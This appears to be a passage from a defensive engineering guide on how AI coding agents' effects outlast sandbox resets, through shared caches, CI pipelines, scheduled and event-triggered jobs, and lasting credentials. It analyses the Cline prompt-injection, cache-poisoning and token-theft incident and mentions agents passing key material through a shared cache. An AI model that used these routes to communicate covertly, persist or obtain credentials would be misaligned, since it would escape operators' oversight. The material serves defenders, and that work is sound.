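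Before letting agents use a shared package store, an operator can test whether they could communicate through it. The operator starts two sandboxes with the agents' normal permissions, requests a made-up package name from one, and looks for any sign of that name from the other. If the name is visible, agents can communicate through the store regardless of its upload settings. A negative result covers only the kind of request the operator tried, so the test should include every operation the package tools support.

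Emptying a shared cache on a schedule is a weaker defence. It limits how long notes and stolen keys remain, and an earlier cleaning might have removed the key material before the agents found it on 19 July. But it does little to separate simultaneous runs. Dozens of OpenAI's agents found the main board within three hours, so even daily cleaning would have left them plenty of time to exchange information.

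A developer who mounts one package download folder into every sandbox faces the same choices on a much smaller scale, because that folder is a shared writable cache. Companies that run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines also face these choices, because Anthropic leaves the setup and network limits of those machines to the company.

If the tasks are known in advance, as in a fixed set of evaluations or training problems, an operator may not need a package store, because the base image can include every required package. This works less well for a coding agent, since a bug fix may need a library that nobody anticipated. For coding agents, a read-only mirror with hash checks is probably the best starting point, and the operator can add a temporary cache for each run if the mirror is too restrictive.

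## Build and release pipelines

OpenAI's agents could pass files between disposable containers because the containers all used the same package store. Many CI pipelines similarly give each job a new runner but let jobs share a cache, and some of those jobs hold credentials for publishing software. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. The theft probably began with an AI agent that could read Cline's repository but not change it.

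### What a CI job leaves behind

On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, a workflow file in the repository lists the events that start a job and the commands the job runs. When the agent fixing the 29 February bug pushes its branch, a typical sequence is:

1. The push starts a job, and GitHub assigns it a runner with a clean disk.
2. The job clones the branch and restores any matching cache, such as a folder of installed packages.
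3. It builds and tests the code, using the secrets that the workflow file requests.
4. It saves a cache for later runs and uploads artifacts, which are files worth keeping, such as a finished program or a test log.
5. GitHub discards the runner.

Discarding the runner is a thorough reset of one machine, but the pipeline keeps state in several other places:

| What remains | Who or what can use it later | What removes it |
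|---|---|---|
| Caches | Later jobs that look for the same key | Deletion, a week without use, or a full cache |
| Artifacts | Later jobs, and people who download them | Deletion or expiry |
| Workflow files and build scripts | Any job that runs from a commit containing them | A new commit on each affected branch |
| Published packages | Anybody who installs them | Withdrawal from the registry, though installed copies remain |
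| Secrets | Later jobs, and anybody who has copied them | Revocation by the service that issued them |

Caches are the easiest pipeline state to discard. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises users to cache only files that a job could download or produce again, so a job without its cache should be slower but still work. An artifact may be the product itself, in which case the release job needs it and depends on the integrity of the job that built it.

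### Which jobs share a cache on GitHub

GitHub decides whether a job can restore a cache based on the job's branch or tag, regardless of which workflow saved the cache. According to GitHub's *Cache action*, an entry must match on its key (a name that often includes a hash of the lockfile), its version (a hash based on the cached folders and the compression tool) and its branch. Jobs on other branches can also restore entries from the default branch, usually called `main`.

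A job testing a fix on an agent's branch can restore packages that a job on `main` saved to the cache. Anything the test job saves stays with the agent's branch, and jobs on `main` can't restore it even after the branch is merged. Two jobs that both run on `main` share a cache, even if one only labels bug reports and the other publishes the product. Until June 2026, both could also write to that cache, whatever their repository permissions and whether or not their workflow files mentioned caching.

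No job can overwrite an existing cache entry, but this protection lasts only until the entry is deleted. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its cache limit, normally 10 GB, and another job can then save different content under the same key.

GitHub changed the rules on 26 June 2026. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, a job can now only read the default branch's cache if it runs in that branch's context and somebody other than a repository collaborator could have triggered it:

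| What starts the job | Access to the default branch's cache |
|---|---|
| A push to the default branch, a timer or a manual start | Read and write |
| A comment on an issue, or `pull_request_target`, which runs the default branch's workflow for an outsider's pull request | Read only |
| An ordinary pull request or a release | Read only in effect, because new entries go to a separate scope |

If GitHub blocks a save, the job logs a warning and continues.

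GitHub has since added a `cache-mode` setting, which sets a workflow's or a single job's cache access to `write`, `read` or `none`. In its proposal, GitHub explained that the cache service would enforce the setting through the token it issues to the job, so no script in the job could get around it. GitHub also recommended `none` for workflows that run AI agents, even if those workflows would not normally use the cache.

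This recommendation matters because the June rule depends on what starts a job, not on what the job reads. Suppose a timer starts an agent every night to sort the day's bug reports. GitHub treats timers as trusted, so the agent's job can write to the cache on `main`, even though any of those reports could contain a prompt injection. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* lists this kind of job among the remaining risks, along with release jobs that restore caches and self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server, which may lack the new restriction. It also reports that GitHub's audit log did not record the cache write in the attack it describes, so an operator may not be able to tell afterwards which job planted an entry.

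### Cline's triage agent and its release job

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new GitHub issue (a bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code, and its runner was disposable.

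The triage job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache scope with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job restored installed packages from the cache. It also held publishing tokens for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions. If the triage job saved altered packages under the key the nightly job looked up, the nightly job could run them with access to those tokens.

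Cline's production release job did not use the cache, but the nightly tokens could publish production versions too. The two extension stores tied a token to a publisher and not to one extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases of its command-line tool. Security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, pointed out all of this in February 2026, after more than a month of trying to reach the company:

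| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then follows up three times without a substantive reply |
| 31 January–3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline removes the triage job and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline |
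| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version of the command-line tool with the old npm token |

### What Khan demonstrated and what is known of the attack

Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key. He opened issues whose titles contained a prompt injection, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan inferred the rest of the attack from GitHub's cache rules and Cline's workflow files, although he had used the same cache technique in reports on other projects.

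The evidence about the real attacker is thinner:

| Step | Khan's basis for it | Evidence that it happened at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| An issue makes Claude run a command | A successful test on a copy | None published |
| The triage job plants a cache entry | Inference from the rules and workflow files | Failed nightly jobs with a trace typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released |
| The nightly job exposes its tokens | Inference from the workflow file | The anonymous claim, and later the use of the npm token |
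| The attacker publishes a production version | Inference from what the tokens allowed | The release of 17 February |

Khan calls the triage job the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done but does not identify the issue that started the attack. The cache was very probably involved, since the failed jobs had restored an entry that lacked the expected packages. It is less certain that a prompt injection put the entry there, because another workflow on the default branch might also have let an outsider run code.

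Cline's later audit found no other unauthorised releases. For npm, Cline compared the published files with the source code. For the two extension stores, it checked that each version matched a Git tag and an authorised workflow run. This check would reveal a version published with a stolen token. It might miss a build altered by a poisoned cache, because that build would also come from an authorised run, but nobody has reported such a build.

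### The token Cline failed to revoke

Cline successfully replaced its extension-store tokens on 9 February, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's token page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline responded to a second warning, the anonymous message of 10 February, by assuring Khan that it had revoked everything.

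At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release left the program itself unchanged and added only an install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. StepSecurity, a monitoring company whose report is included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, detected the release 14 minutes after publication. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the altered one was current for about eight hours.

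The package had around 90,000 downloads a week, or an average of roughly 4,300 in eight hours, though some would have been of older versions. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so affected users had to uninstall it separately.

According to Rizwan, Cline made these changes:

- It removed the AI triage workflows, and any future ones will have read-only access and no shell.
- It stopped using GitHub's cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials.
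- It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with short-lived credentials issued to a specific workflow.
- Staff now confirm a revocation by testing the old credential itself.

The last change takes a few minutes and would have prevented the 17 February release on its own. Cline already required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the requirement applied only to its workflow, and anyone with the npm token could bypass that by publishing directly.

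### When an agent's commit changes the job

An agent that can push code has another way to affect the pipeline. GitHub ordinarily follows the workflow file in the commit that triggers a job, so the author of a commit may also be able to rewrite the job. Suppose the agent fixing the date bug can push to one branch and has no other credentials, while the project's CI tests use a key to a cloud account:

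1. The agent edits the workflow file, or a script that the workflow runs, and pushes its branch.
2. The push starts a job on a new runner.
3. GitHub supplies the cloud key because the workflow file requests it.
4. The agent's commands run with access to the key.

This can happen even if the operator has already destroyed the agent's sandbox, and the agent does not need to be malicious. If a test fails only in CI, an agent might add a command that saves the whole working folder, including a settings file that contains the key, as an artifact for inspection.

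GitHub said in July 2026, when it announced a new safeguard, that attackers had recently used stolen GitHub credentials to push workflows that steal more credentials from CI.

GitHub requires a separate permission before a token can change workflow files, and few coding agents need it. An agent without that permission can still change the build files, install scripts and test configuration that a job also runs. Keeping valuable secrets out of any job that runs unreviewed code is therefore more effective than withholding the permission.

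In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub said that secrets applied to a whole repository or organisation, and that it planned to let users tie them to a branch or a particular workflow. A modified workflow would then receive no secrets. An unmodified workflow that calls a modified script would presumably still receive them, so a team whose agents edit build scripts would do better to tie secrets to a branch that only reviewed code can reach.

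An agent can also push to a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. According to GitHub's roadmap, ordinary pull-request jobs for outside contributions run without the repository's secrets or write access. These restrictions also suit an agent, as long as the team leaves them on, but tests that need a real account can't run until somebody has reviewed the code.

A job can change even if nobody edits its workflow file. Many workflows use actions, which are reusable steps that other people publish, and refer to them by a version tag. The publisher can later move that tag to different code, so GitHub recommends specifying the exact commit instead. Somebody then has to update these references, and an agent's pull request that changes one deserves the same scrutiny as one that adds a dependency.

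### Approval before an agent's changes run

By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can trigger its workflows. In June 2026, GitHub introduced rules, now generally available, that separate permission to trigger workflows from write access. Administrators can specify which people, roles and apps may trigger workflows, and which events may start them. For example, they could let an agent push code without letting its pushes start jobs, or allow pull-request tests but reserve manually started release jobs for maintainers. A trial mode shows which runs the rules would have blocked, so a team can correct mistakes in the rules before enforcing them.

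Since July, GitHub has also automatically held some workflow runs it considers suspicious until a collaborator with write access approves them. Approval requires a logged-in web session, so an agent with only an access token can't approve its own job. GitHub's announcement doesn't include the criteria for identifying suspicious runs. The protection covers only public repositories on github.com, so companies need their own rules for private ones.

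Requiring approval for every job would slow an agent down. If it pushes eight times during a task and waits 15 minutes for a person to approve each push, the task takes two hours longer. A pipeline can avoid most of this delay by automatically running tests that have no access to secrets and requiring approval only before a job that can publish, deploy or read production data.

For those jobs, the reviewer has to check the scripts the workflow calls as well as the workflow file. Once somebody merges a change to the default branch, later jobs run it with that branch's access, so approving a single run does not replace reviewing the commit.

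### Controls on release jobs and what they cost

The last column of this table assumes the attacker took the likely route from the triage job, through the cache, to the nightly job.

| Control | Main cost | Would it have stopped the Cline attack? |
|---|---|---|
| No shell for an agent that reads strangers' text | The agent can't run code to investigate a bug | Yes, at the first step |
| No cache in release jobs | Slower releases | Yes, before the token theft |
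| Separate cache scopes, or read-only access for untrusted jobs | Some jobs can't save a cache | Yes, before the token theft |
| Approval before agent-written changes trigger jobs | Delay and reviewers' time | No, because the route needed no commit |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Setup for each registry and CI service | It would have stopped the release of 17 February, but not one made during a poisoned run |
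| Human approval of each release on npm | A person has to be available for every release | Probably, if the stolen token could not publish directly |
| A separate account and package for nightly releases | More accounts to manage, and users have to install a different package | No, but it would have protected users of production versions |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | A hardened build platform, and less sharing between builds | Yes, if the platform isolated the cache |

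Removing the cache from release jobs is probably the best first step. If reinstalling packages adds five minutes to a nightly build, it uses about 30 more hours of machine time a year, and hardly anyone has to wait for it. Removing the cache also works regardless of how an attacker got into it. A job that handles no credentials can keep its cache with much less risk.

A separate cache scope preserves more of the speed. GitHub's June change should cover Cline's triage job, because the job ran on the default branch and outsiders could trigger it by opening an issue, although the change does not name that event. Projects that relied on such jobs to fill the cache now need another workflow, such as one started by a push.

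Giving each workflow its own cache keys does not adequately replace a separate scope. GitHub includes such keys in its advice on cache poisoning, but a key is only a name, and an attacker could have copied the names from Cline's public workflow files. GitHub also suggests signing cache contents and checking the signature before use. That would have worked at Cline if the triage job had no access to the signing key, but Cline would have had to manage and protect that key.

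A release job that can write to the cache can usually read from it too. One user who replied to GitHub's `cache-mode` proposal objected to its example of a release job with `write` access, because a nightly build could poison the cache that the release job restores. Release jobs should therefore use `none`. An agent that can edit workflow files could change this setting, which is another reason not to let agents edit those files.

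#### Short-lived credentials and staged releases

npm's trusted publishing removes the stored token. When a release job runs, GitHub vouches for the workflow's identity and the registry accepts a credential that soon expires. At Cline, about two weeks passed between the suspicious nightly runs and the unauthorised release, so a credential of this kind would have been useless by then. Malicious code inside the real release workflow could still publish during the run, however, because it would have that workflow's identity.

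Staged publishing closes part of this gap. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how npm can hold a finished package in a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it. GitHub made this generally available in May, three months after the Cline release. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) reports that an automated job can add a package to the queue without two-factor authentication, but a person must complete a two-factor check to release it.

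An unexpected version 2.3.0 in the queue would probably have made a maintainer suspicious. A poisoned nightly build would be harder to spot because it would arrive at the usual time under the expected version number, so the maintainer would have to compare its contents with the source code. Someone would also have to approve nightly releases every day, which removes much of the benefit of automating them.

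For now, both features are optional. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that GitHub applied its moderate protections automatically and left the strongest ones for projects to adopt. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub plans to stop letting npm access tokens publish directly in January 2027. A stolen token will then be able to stage a release but not complete it.

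#### SLSA's isolation requirement

A disposable runner does not by itself satisfy SLSA's isolation requirement. An earlier version of the standard defined an isolated build as free of influence from other builds, "whether prior or concurrent". A cache entry from the triage job is such an influence, so the nightly job could start on a clean machine and still fail the requirement. The current version makes the build platform responsible for keeping builds apart, so the platform must prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses.

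In SLSA's *Build* track, Level 2 protects against tampering after a build and Level 3 against tampering during it. Level 2 requires signed provenance, a record of how the platform produced a package. If a poisoned cache had altered one of Cline's nightly builds, the record could have correctly named Cline's repository, commit and workflow even though the package was malicious. Provenance is more useful against a release like the one on 17 February, which did not come from Cline's workflow, but only if somebody checks for it before installing the package.

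A team can test its pipeline by building the same commit with and without the cache and comparing the results. This roughly doubles build time. Some projects also produce slightly different files on every build, so the comparison will raise false alarms until the team fixes the cause.

#### Protection for people who install the package

Users of a package can't control its publisher's pipeline, but they can limit what a bad release does to them. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs install scripts by default. The unauthorised Cline release changed only an install script, so it would have had no effect on a user with this setting. The new default breaks projects that depend on install scripts, and an attacker can get around it by altering the program itself.

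Waiting before an upgrade protects against both kinds of change. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days before it suggests a new version, much longer than the eight hours Cline needed to replace the bad one. However, users may also wait longer for ordinary bug fixes, and the delay helps only if somebody detects the problem in that time.

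## Scheduled jobs, event triggers and lasting credentials

Cline's nightly release job started on a timer and held a publishing token that still worked after Cline thought it had revoked the token. Either a timer or a credential can make an effect outlast a reset, even without a poisoned cache or a planted file.

### Why a schedule outlasts a reset

A scheduled job has a definition, which specifies what to run and when, and a scheduler, the program that reads the definition and starts the job. Suppose the agent that fixed the 29 February bug also sets up a daily job to rerun the date tests and repair any failure:

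1. The agent saves the job with a scheduler outside its sandbox.
2. The session ends, and the operator destroys the sandbox.
3. The next morning, the scheduler starts a new session in a clean sandbox and gives the agent the saved instructions.
4. The operator destroys that sandbox too, and the scheduler starts another the day after.

Each reset of the sandbox works, but none of them changes the scheduled job's definition. A schedule also makes it almost certain that a later session will read the stored state, which is the third condition for persistence. A file planted in a repository has no effect until somebody starts a session there, whereas a scheduler starts the session itself.

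Whether a reset stops a timer depends on where the timer runs:

| Location | Example | Does destroying the sandbox stop it? | What else stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | A `cron` entry, or a loop in an open agent session | Yes | Ending the process |
| The host | A scheduled task in a desktop app | No | Deleting it on the host |
| A cluster | A Kubernetes CronJob | No | Deleting it from the cluster |
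| A repository | A workflow file with a timer | No | A commit that removes it |
| A vendor account | A Claude Code cloud task | No | Pausing or deleting it in the account |

According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt only while the session is open, and recurring tasks expire after seven days, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". However, resuming an old session restores most tasks that haven't expired, so saving the conversation may also preserve the timer. In one configuration, Claude Code saves long-lasting tasks to a file in the project's `.claude` folder, which outlasts the sandbox if the project folder is mounted from outside it. Operators can turn off the scheduler with an environment variable.

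The Claude desktop app runs scheduled tasks on the host, and each run starts a fresh session with access to the user's files. Users can create these tasks by asking Claude in any desktop session, and Claude can schedule them more often than the hourly limit in the app's form. The app keeps each task's prompt in a file in the home directory, separate from the schedule. Edits to that file take effect at the next run, so someone who checks only the list of schedules would miss a changed prompt. Deleting a task leaves the prompt's folder on disk.

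### Claude Code's cloud tasks

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* announced routines, which run in the cloud. Anthropic now calls them "scheduled tasks", though the old name remains in some menus. A task consists of a saved prompt, one or more repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to outside services such as Slack. Each run starts a new session with a fresh clone of each repository, usually from the default branch.

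Runs must be at least an hour apart, so a job can run up to 168 times a week. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run would be about 15% in a week and over 99.9% in a year. The minimum interval limits how often a bad job can run but doesn't stop it, so an hourly job needs an end date in case everyone forgets about it.

By default, a task includes all the user's connectors, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. Connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so it bypasses the sandbox's list of allowed hosts. A task that only needs to run tests may be able to post in Slack under the user's name until somebody removes the Slack connector.

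Two of the limits on a run have changed since July 2026:

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Anthropic described runs as having no approval prompts | A classifier model normally allows or blocks risky actions, and some runs stop to wait for a person |
| Branches | Claude could push only to branches starting with `claude/`, unless the user lifted the restriction | Claude uses such branches unless the saved prompt names another, and GitHub's rules have to enforce any limit |

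The first change adds a check, but a run that stops at night may wait until morning for an answer. The second change leaves more to the operator. A GitHub branch rule does not stop a run on Anthropic's machines if the user's own GitHub access can bypass it.

Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment, not as untrusted text found during the work. The prompt cannot count as approval for a particular action, but it has much more authority than a web page or a bug report. A prompt injection that got into a saved prompt would have that authority in every later run.

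The `/schedule` command, which creates and edits scheduled tasks, does not work inside a cloud session, so an agent that has read a malicious bug report in a cloud sandbox can't use it to leave instructions for later agents. Somebody has to create the task from the web, the desktop app or a terminal outside the cloud.

The restriction covers only one way to schedule a job. An agent that can edit workflow files could instead add a timer to the repository, and an agent in a terminal on the developer's own computer can save a task through `/schedule`. A developer who uses that command should check the whole prompt, the time and the frequency before Claude saves the task.

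In a task's history, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the owner has to read the transcript to find out what Claude did. Disconnecting GitHub doesn't reliably stop a task. The task skips its runs while GitHub is disconnected, but it resumes automatically if the user reconnects within 72 hours. Pausing or deleting the task prevents this.

### Codex and Cursor automations

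OpenAI's Codex app and Cursor offer similar features under the name "automations". The Codex details date from spring 2026 and the others from November.

| | Claude Code cloud tasks | Codex automations | Cursor Automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a run takes place | A new virtual machine | The user's computer, in the project folder or a new worktree | A cloud sandbox |
| What a run can inherit | The repository and the setup snapshot | The project folder and, optionally, a conversation | The repository and saved memories |
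| Approval during a run | A classifier, and sometimes a person | None, if the organisation allows that | None for terminal commands |
| Can an agent create one? | Not with `/schedule` in a cloud session | Yes | Yes, from a local session |

According to OpenAI's *Automations*, a project automation can start only while the app is running. Switching off the computer therefore stops these runs, but not cloud tasks. The project folder isn't reset between runs, so a run that works in it starts with whatever the last one left there.

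Codex automations run without asking for approval unless an administrator forbids this. Codex can use a second model to review risky actions in place of a person, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when approvals are off, there is "nothing to review". The sandbox settings are therefore the main limit on what an automation can do. In the mode that lets an agent write to its workspace, actions that need the network or files outside the workspace fail unless a rule allows them, while full access lets them go ahead. Automations use the user's default settings, so a developer who changes the default to full access for an afternoon's work and forgets to change it back also gives overnight jobs full access.

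OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) says that Codex can schedule future work for itself and continue a task over days or weeks. This is useful for following a slow code review, but it also lets an agent that has read untrusted review comments decide what a later run will do. Anthropic's restriction on `/schedule` makes this harder in the cloud. Skills can also create automations, so anyone who removes a suspicious Skill should check for jobs it set up.

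One of OpenAI's sample automations reads the past day's session records and improves the user's personal Skills. If those records contain a prompt injection, the scheduled run could copy it into a Skill that later sessions load. A person should review the changes before later sessions use them.

Cursor's *Automations* describes a memory store that is outside the agent's working filesystem and that each automation can read and write by default. Cursor warns that untrusted input can lead to malicious memories that affect later runs. An operator can turn the store off for any automation that reads untrusted input.

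### Runs that start from an event

An event can also start a job, such as a new pull request, a message to a web address (a webhook) or a call from another program. The job's definition survives a reset, as a timer's does, but other people and other agents can decide when the job runs and supply some of what it reads.

Anthropic gives each Claude Code task its own token, which other programs can use to start only that task. The caller can add text, such as the details of an alert. Claude receives this text labeled as untrusted, with an instruction to ignore any commands in it unless the saved prompt allows them. Someone who steals the token can therefore start runs but can't directly give Claude orders.

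How well the label works depends on the saved prompt. "Investigate the alert in the message" directs Claude to treat the text as evidence, while "do what the message asks" removes the protection. The token should also be on the operator's list of credentials, because it works until someone deletes or regenerates it.

A pull request can affect what the agent loads as well as what it reads. Claude Code's scheduled runs normally start from the default branch, but a run triggered by a pull request usually starts from that pull request's latest commit. The clone then contains unreviewed instruction files, and possibly hooks that an earlier agent wrote. A review agent that runs this way should have little access, because it may run the change it is supposed to check.

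Vendors prevent some of the riskiest events from triggering automations. Cursor does not run most pull-request automations on forks. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that automations for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, ignore events from people without write access unless the user opts in. These rules protect against strangers, but another agent on the same project can usually still trigger automations because it has write access.

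#### When one agent's output starts another

Suppose a team uses one automation to review pull requests and another to act on comments:

1. An agent opens a pull request with the date fix.
2. The pull request starts a review agent, which comments that a test is missing.
3. The comment starts a repair agent, which pushes a test.
4. The push starts the review agent again.

Cursor offers triggers for all of these events. The loop is inferred from that list rather than from a reported incident, and a product may ignore some events that its own agents cause. A team should test the combination before leaving it unattended.

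Every agent in the loop can have a new sandbox because the pull request stores the state. If the first agent copied a prompt injection into its description, each later agent could read and repeat it.

The length of such a chain depends on *r*, the average number of further runs that each run starts. One event leads on average to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … runs, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1. The average is two runs when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, as with two automations that always respond to each other.

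Rate limits slow a loop without ending it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives limits of 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across a user's tasks. The daily limit equals 24 hours of runs at the hourly limit, so it does little to slow a loop already running at that rate. Anthropic drops GitHub events above its hourly limits but accepts new ones when the next hour begins.

Requiring human approval is more reliable. GitHub doesn't run Actions workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access approves them. This interrupts any loop that passes through CI. However, GitHub describes the rule only for workflows, so it may not stop an automation that responds to the pull request directly. Copilot's filter on outsiders does little to prevent loops, because GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the user who created the automation.

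In GitHub's system for agent workflows, a workflow can also run a search before it starts and skip the run if there are matches, as GitHub's *Triggers* explains. If the repair agent labels its pull requests, its workflow can skip runs while a pull request with that label is open. The agent cannot decide to ignore this check, because it happens before the agent starts. But the agent must not be able to remove the label.

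### Credentials as surviving state

A session can also leave behind a way to get back in. Four kinds of change at an outside service have this effect:

| What the session leaves | Who has access later | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A new account | Anyone with its password or key | Disabling the account |
| A long-lived token | Anyone with a copy | Revocation or expiry |
| A public key added to an existing account | Whoever holds the matching private key | Removing the key from the account |
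| A new permission for the agent's usual account | Every later session that uses the account | Removing the permission |

A new account or token helps only someone who knows the secret, so the agent that creates one has to pass the secret on. OpenAI's agents did this when they left signing-key material in a shared cache. Planting a public key or widening an existing account's rights doesn't require a hidden file or message. An attacker who plants a public key already has the private key. If an agent gives its usual account wider rights, the next agent gets them when it logs in as normal from a clean sandbox, perhaps without knowing that anything changed.

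The operator has to look for all four changes at the service itself.

### Proxies, early removal and short expiry

Operators can limit what an agent does with a credential by keeping it in a proxy, removing it before the agent starts, or making it expire quickly.

| Approach | Can the agent use the credential? | Does a stolen copy work later? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy outside the sandbox | Yes, for approved hosts | The agent has no copy to steal | The agent can still misuse the access |
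| Removal before the agent starts | No | Only if setup left a copy behind | The agent can't do work that needs it |
| Short expiry | Yes | Until it expires | Harm done before expiry remains |

OpenAI offers a proxy for sandboxes that developers run through its Agents API. The sandbox receives a variable that holds a placeholder instead of the real secret, so a program that prints the variable prints only the placeholder. When a program sends the placeholder to an approved host over an encrypted connection, the proxy replaces it with the secret.

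Anthropic has added a similar feature, called network secrets, to Claude Code's cloud sessions. In July, these sessions had no dedicated store for secrets, and Anthropic's guide to routines suggested storing API keys in environment variables. Any command in a session can read those variables, and so can anyone who uses the environment. A team that set up tasks before the change should move its keys to network secrets and then replace them, since earlier sessions could have copied the old ones.

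OpenAI's proxy can't supply a secret for calculations inside the sandbox, such as signing a file, so the developer has to provide a separate tool that does this outside the sandbox. The proxy also doesn't cover self-hosted sandboxes. For those, OpenAI issues a key that the agent's code can read but that only permits connecting an environment. Any key that has to be in a sandbox should be similarly limited.

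The more serious weakness is that an agent may be able to use the credential hidden in the proxy to create another that it holds itself. Suppose the proxy's token allows adding login keys to a GitHub account. The agent sends an ordinary request through the proxy, GitHub adds the key, and the agent can then use that key without the proxy, even though the proxy never revealed its token. The token should therefore lack permission to create accounts, tokens or keys, or to change anyone's access.

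Removing a secret before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud service does after setup, also prevents this kind of misuse. This works for a private package registry password that only the setup script needs, but not for a token the agent needs to push its work.

Short expiry limits how long a stolen token works. A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime remains valid for half that lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day token. But many services also issue a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens, so a one-hour expiry achieves little if the sandbox contains the refresh token. OpenAI's system can store the refresh token outside the sandbox and renew the access token itself. Expiry doesn't remove an account that the agent created while the token was valid.

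For most coding agents, it is probably best to keep a narrow, short-lived token for the agent's own work in a proxy and remove setup secrets before the agent starts. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's store does not revoke it with the provider or stop a running session, and a sandbox that is already running keeps the old secret after the stored one is updated. An operator who suspects a leak should revoke the token at the provider and end any session that was using it.

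### Controls on jobs and tokens

The safest rule is to let an agent propose a job but require a person to confirm it. Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* describes this rule for the company's assistant. Some organisations may want a stricter one. Anthropic lets owners of Team and Enterprise accounts turn off cloud tasks for everyone, which also stops existing tasks. Enterprise customers can also restrict cloud tasks to certain roles. With Copilot, anyone with write access to a repository can create an automation unless an administrator has disabled the feature.

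Each job also needs a named owner who will notice if it goes wrong. Running a job under a shared service account means it doesn't depend on one person's login, but makes the owner harder to identify. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* notes that commits from such automations don't credit a person as co-author, so the team has to record the owner somewhere else. Cursor does give each newly saved service-account automation its own account, so an administrator can cut off one job without affecting the rest.

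An end date stops a scheduled job from running on after everyone has forgotten it. GitHub's agent workflows have a `stop-after` setting, which accepts a date or a period such as seven days. A period restarts whenever somebody recompiles the workflow, so routine maintenance can keep postponing the end date. A fixed date should avoid this. If a product has no such setting, the owner can put a review date in the job's name and delete the job if nobody renews it.

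The permissions for each run should match the task. The daily date-test job needs access to one repository, permission to push to its own branch and no connectors. Cursor warns that connecting a tool server gives the agent every tool on it, so a job that only reads bug reports may need a server with fewer tools. On the Claude desktop app, the owner should also check the task's "Always allowed" list, because approvals given during a test run also apply to later runs.

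Somebody should regularly list every job and token and remove those without an owner or a current purpose. An unwanted hourly job could run more than 700 times between monthly checks, so jobs with valuable access need more frequent checks or an alert when someone creates one.

No single screen shows every job. The Claude desktop app lists a user's local and cloud tasks together, but cloud tasks belong to individual accounts and aren't shared with teammates. Copilot automations are private to their creators. Repository administrators can see only the sessions that these automations start, so they can't find one that hasn't run yet. Cursor's administrators can view and disable private automations, but the audit log doesn't record them.

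Deleting a job may leave behind credentials or copies of the job. Cursor revokes an automation's own keys when someone deletes it, but tokens from other services have to be revoked separately. ChatGPT users can share a task through a link, and anyone who schedules it gets an independent copy. Deleting the link doesn't remove those copies, so their owners have to delete them.

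## When to keep state between sessions

Resetting a sandbox also discards work that the next session could have used, and in 2026 several vendors began to keep that work. In January, Kurt Mackey of the hosting company Fly.io wrote in *Code And Let Live* that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". He was introducing Sprites, virtual machines that have a 100 GB disk and last until the user deletes them, and he acknowledges that he is trying to sell a product.

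Other vendors gave similar reasons. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) explains that agents had been losing their code and installed packages whenever a session stopped. In May, Vercel announced in *Sandbox persistence is now GA* that its sandboxes would save their files by default. Version 1 of Vercel's library discarded them, so a team that upgrades without changing its settings will start keeping state. Google made its Agent Sandbox generally available the same month. Royal and Hockin's *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (2026) emphasises cost. Agents work in short bursts, so Google can suspend an idle one and resume it in seconds.

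### What repeated resets cost

Slow setup is a weak reason to keep an agent's disk between sessions. Mackey complains that an agent has to rebuild the whole development environment for every pull request, but setup snapshots, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic save, already avoid most of that wait.

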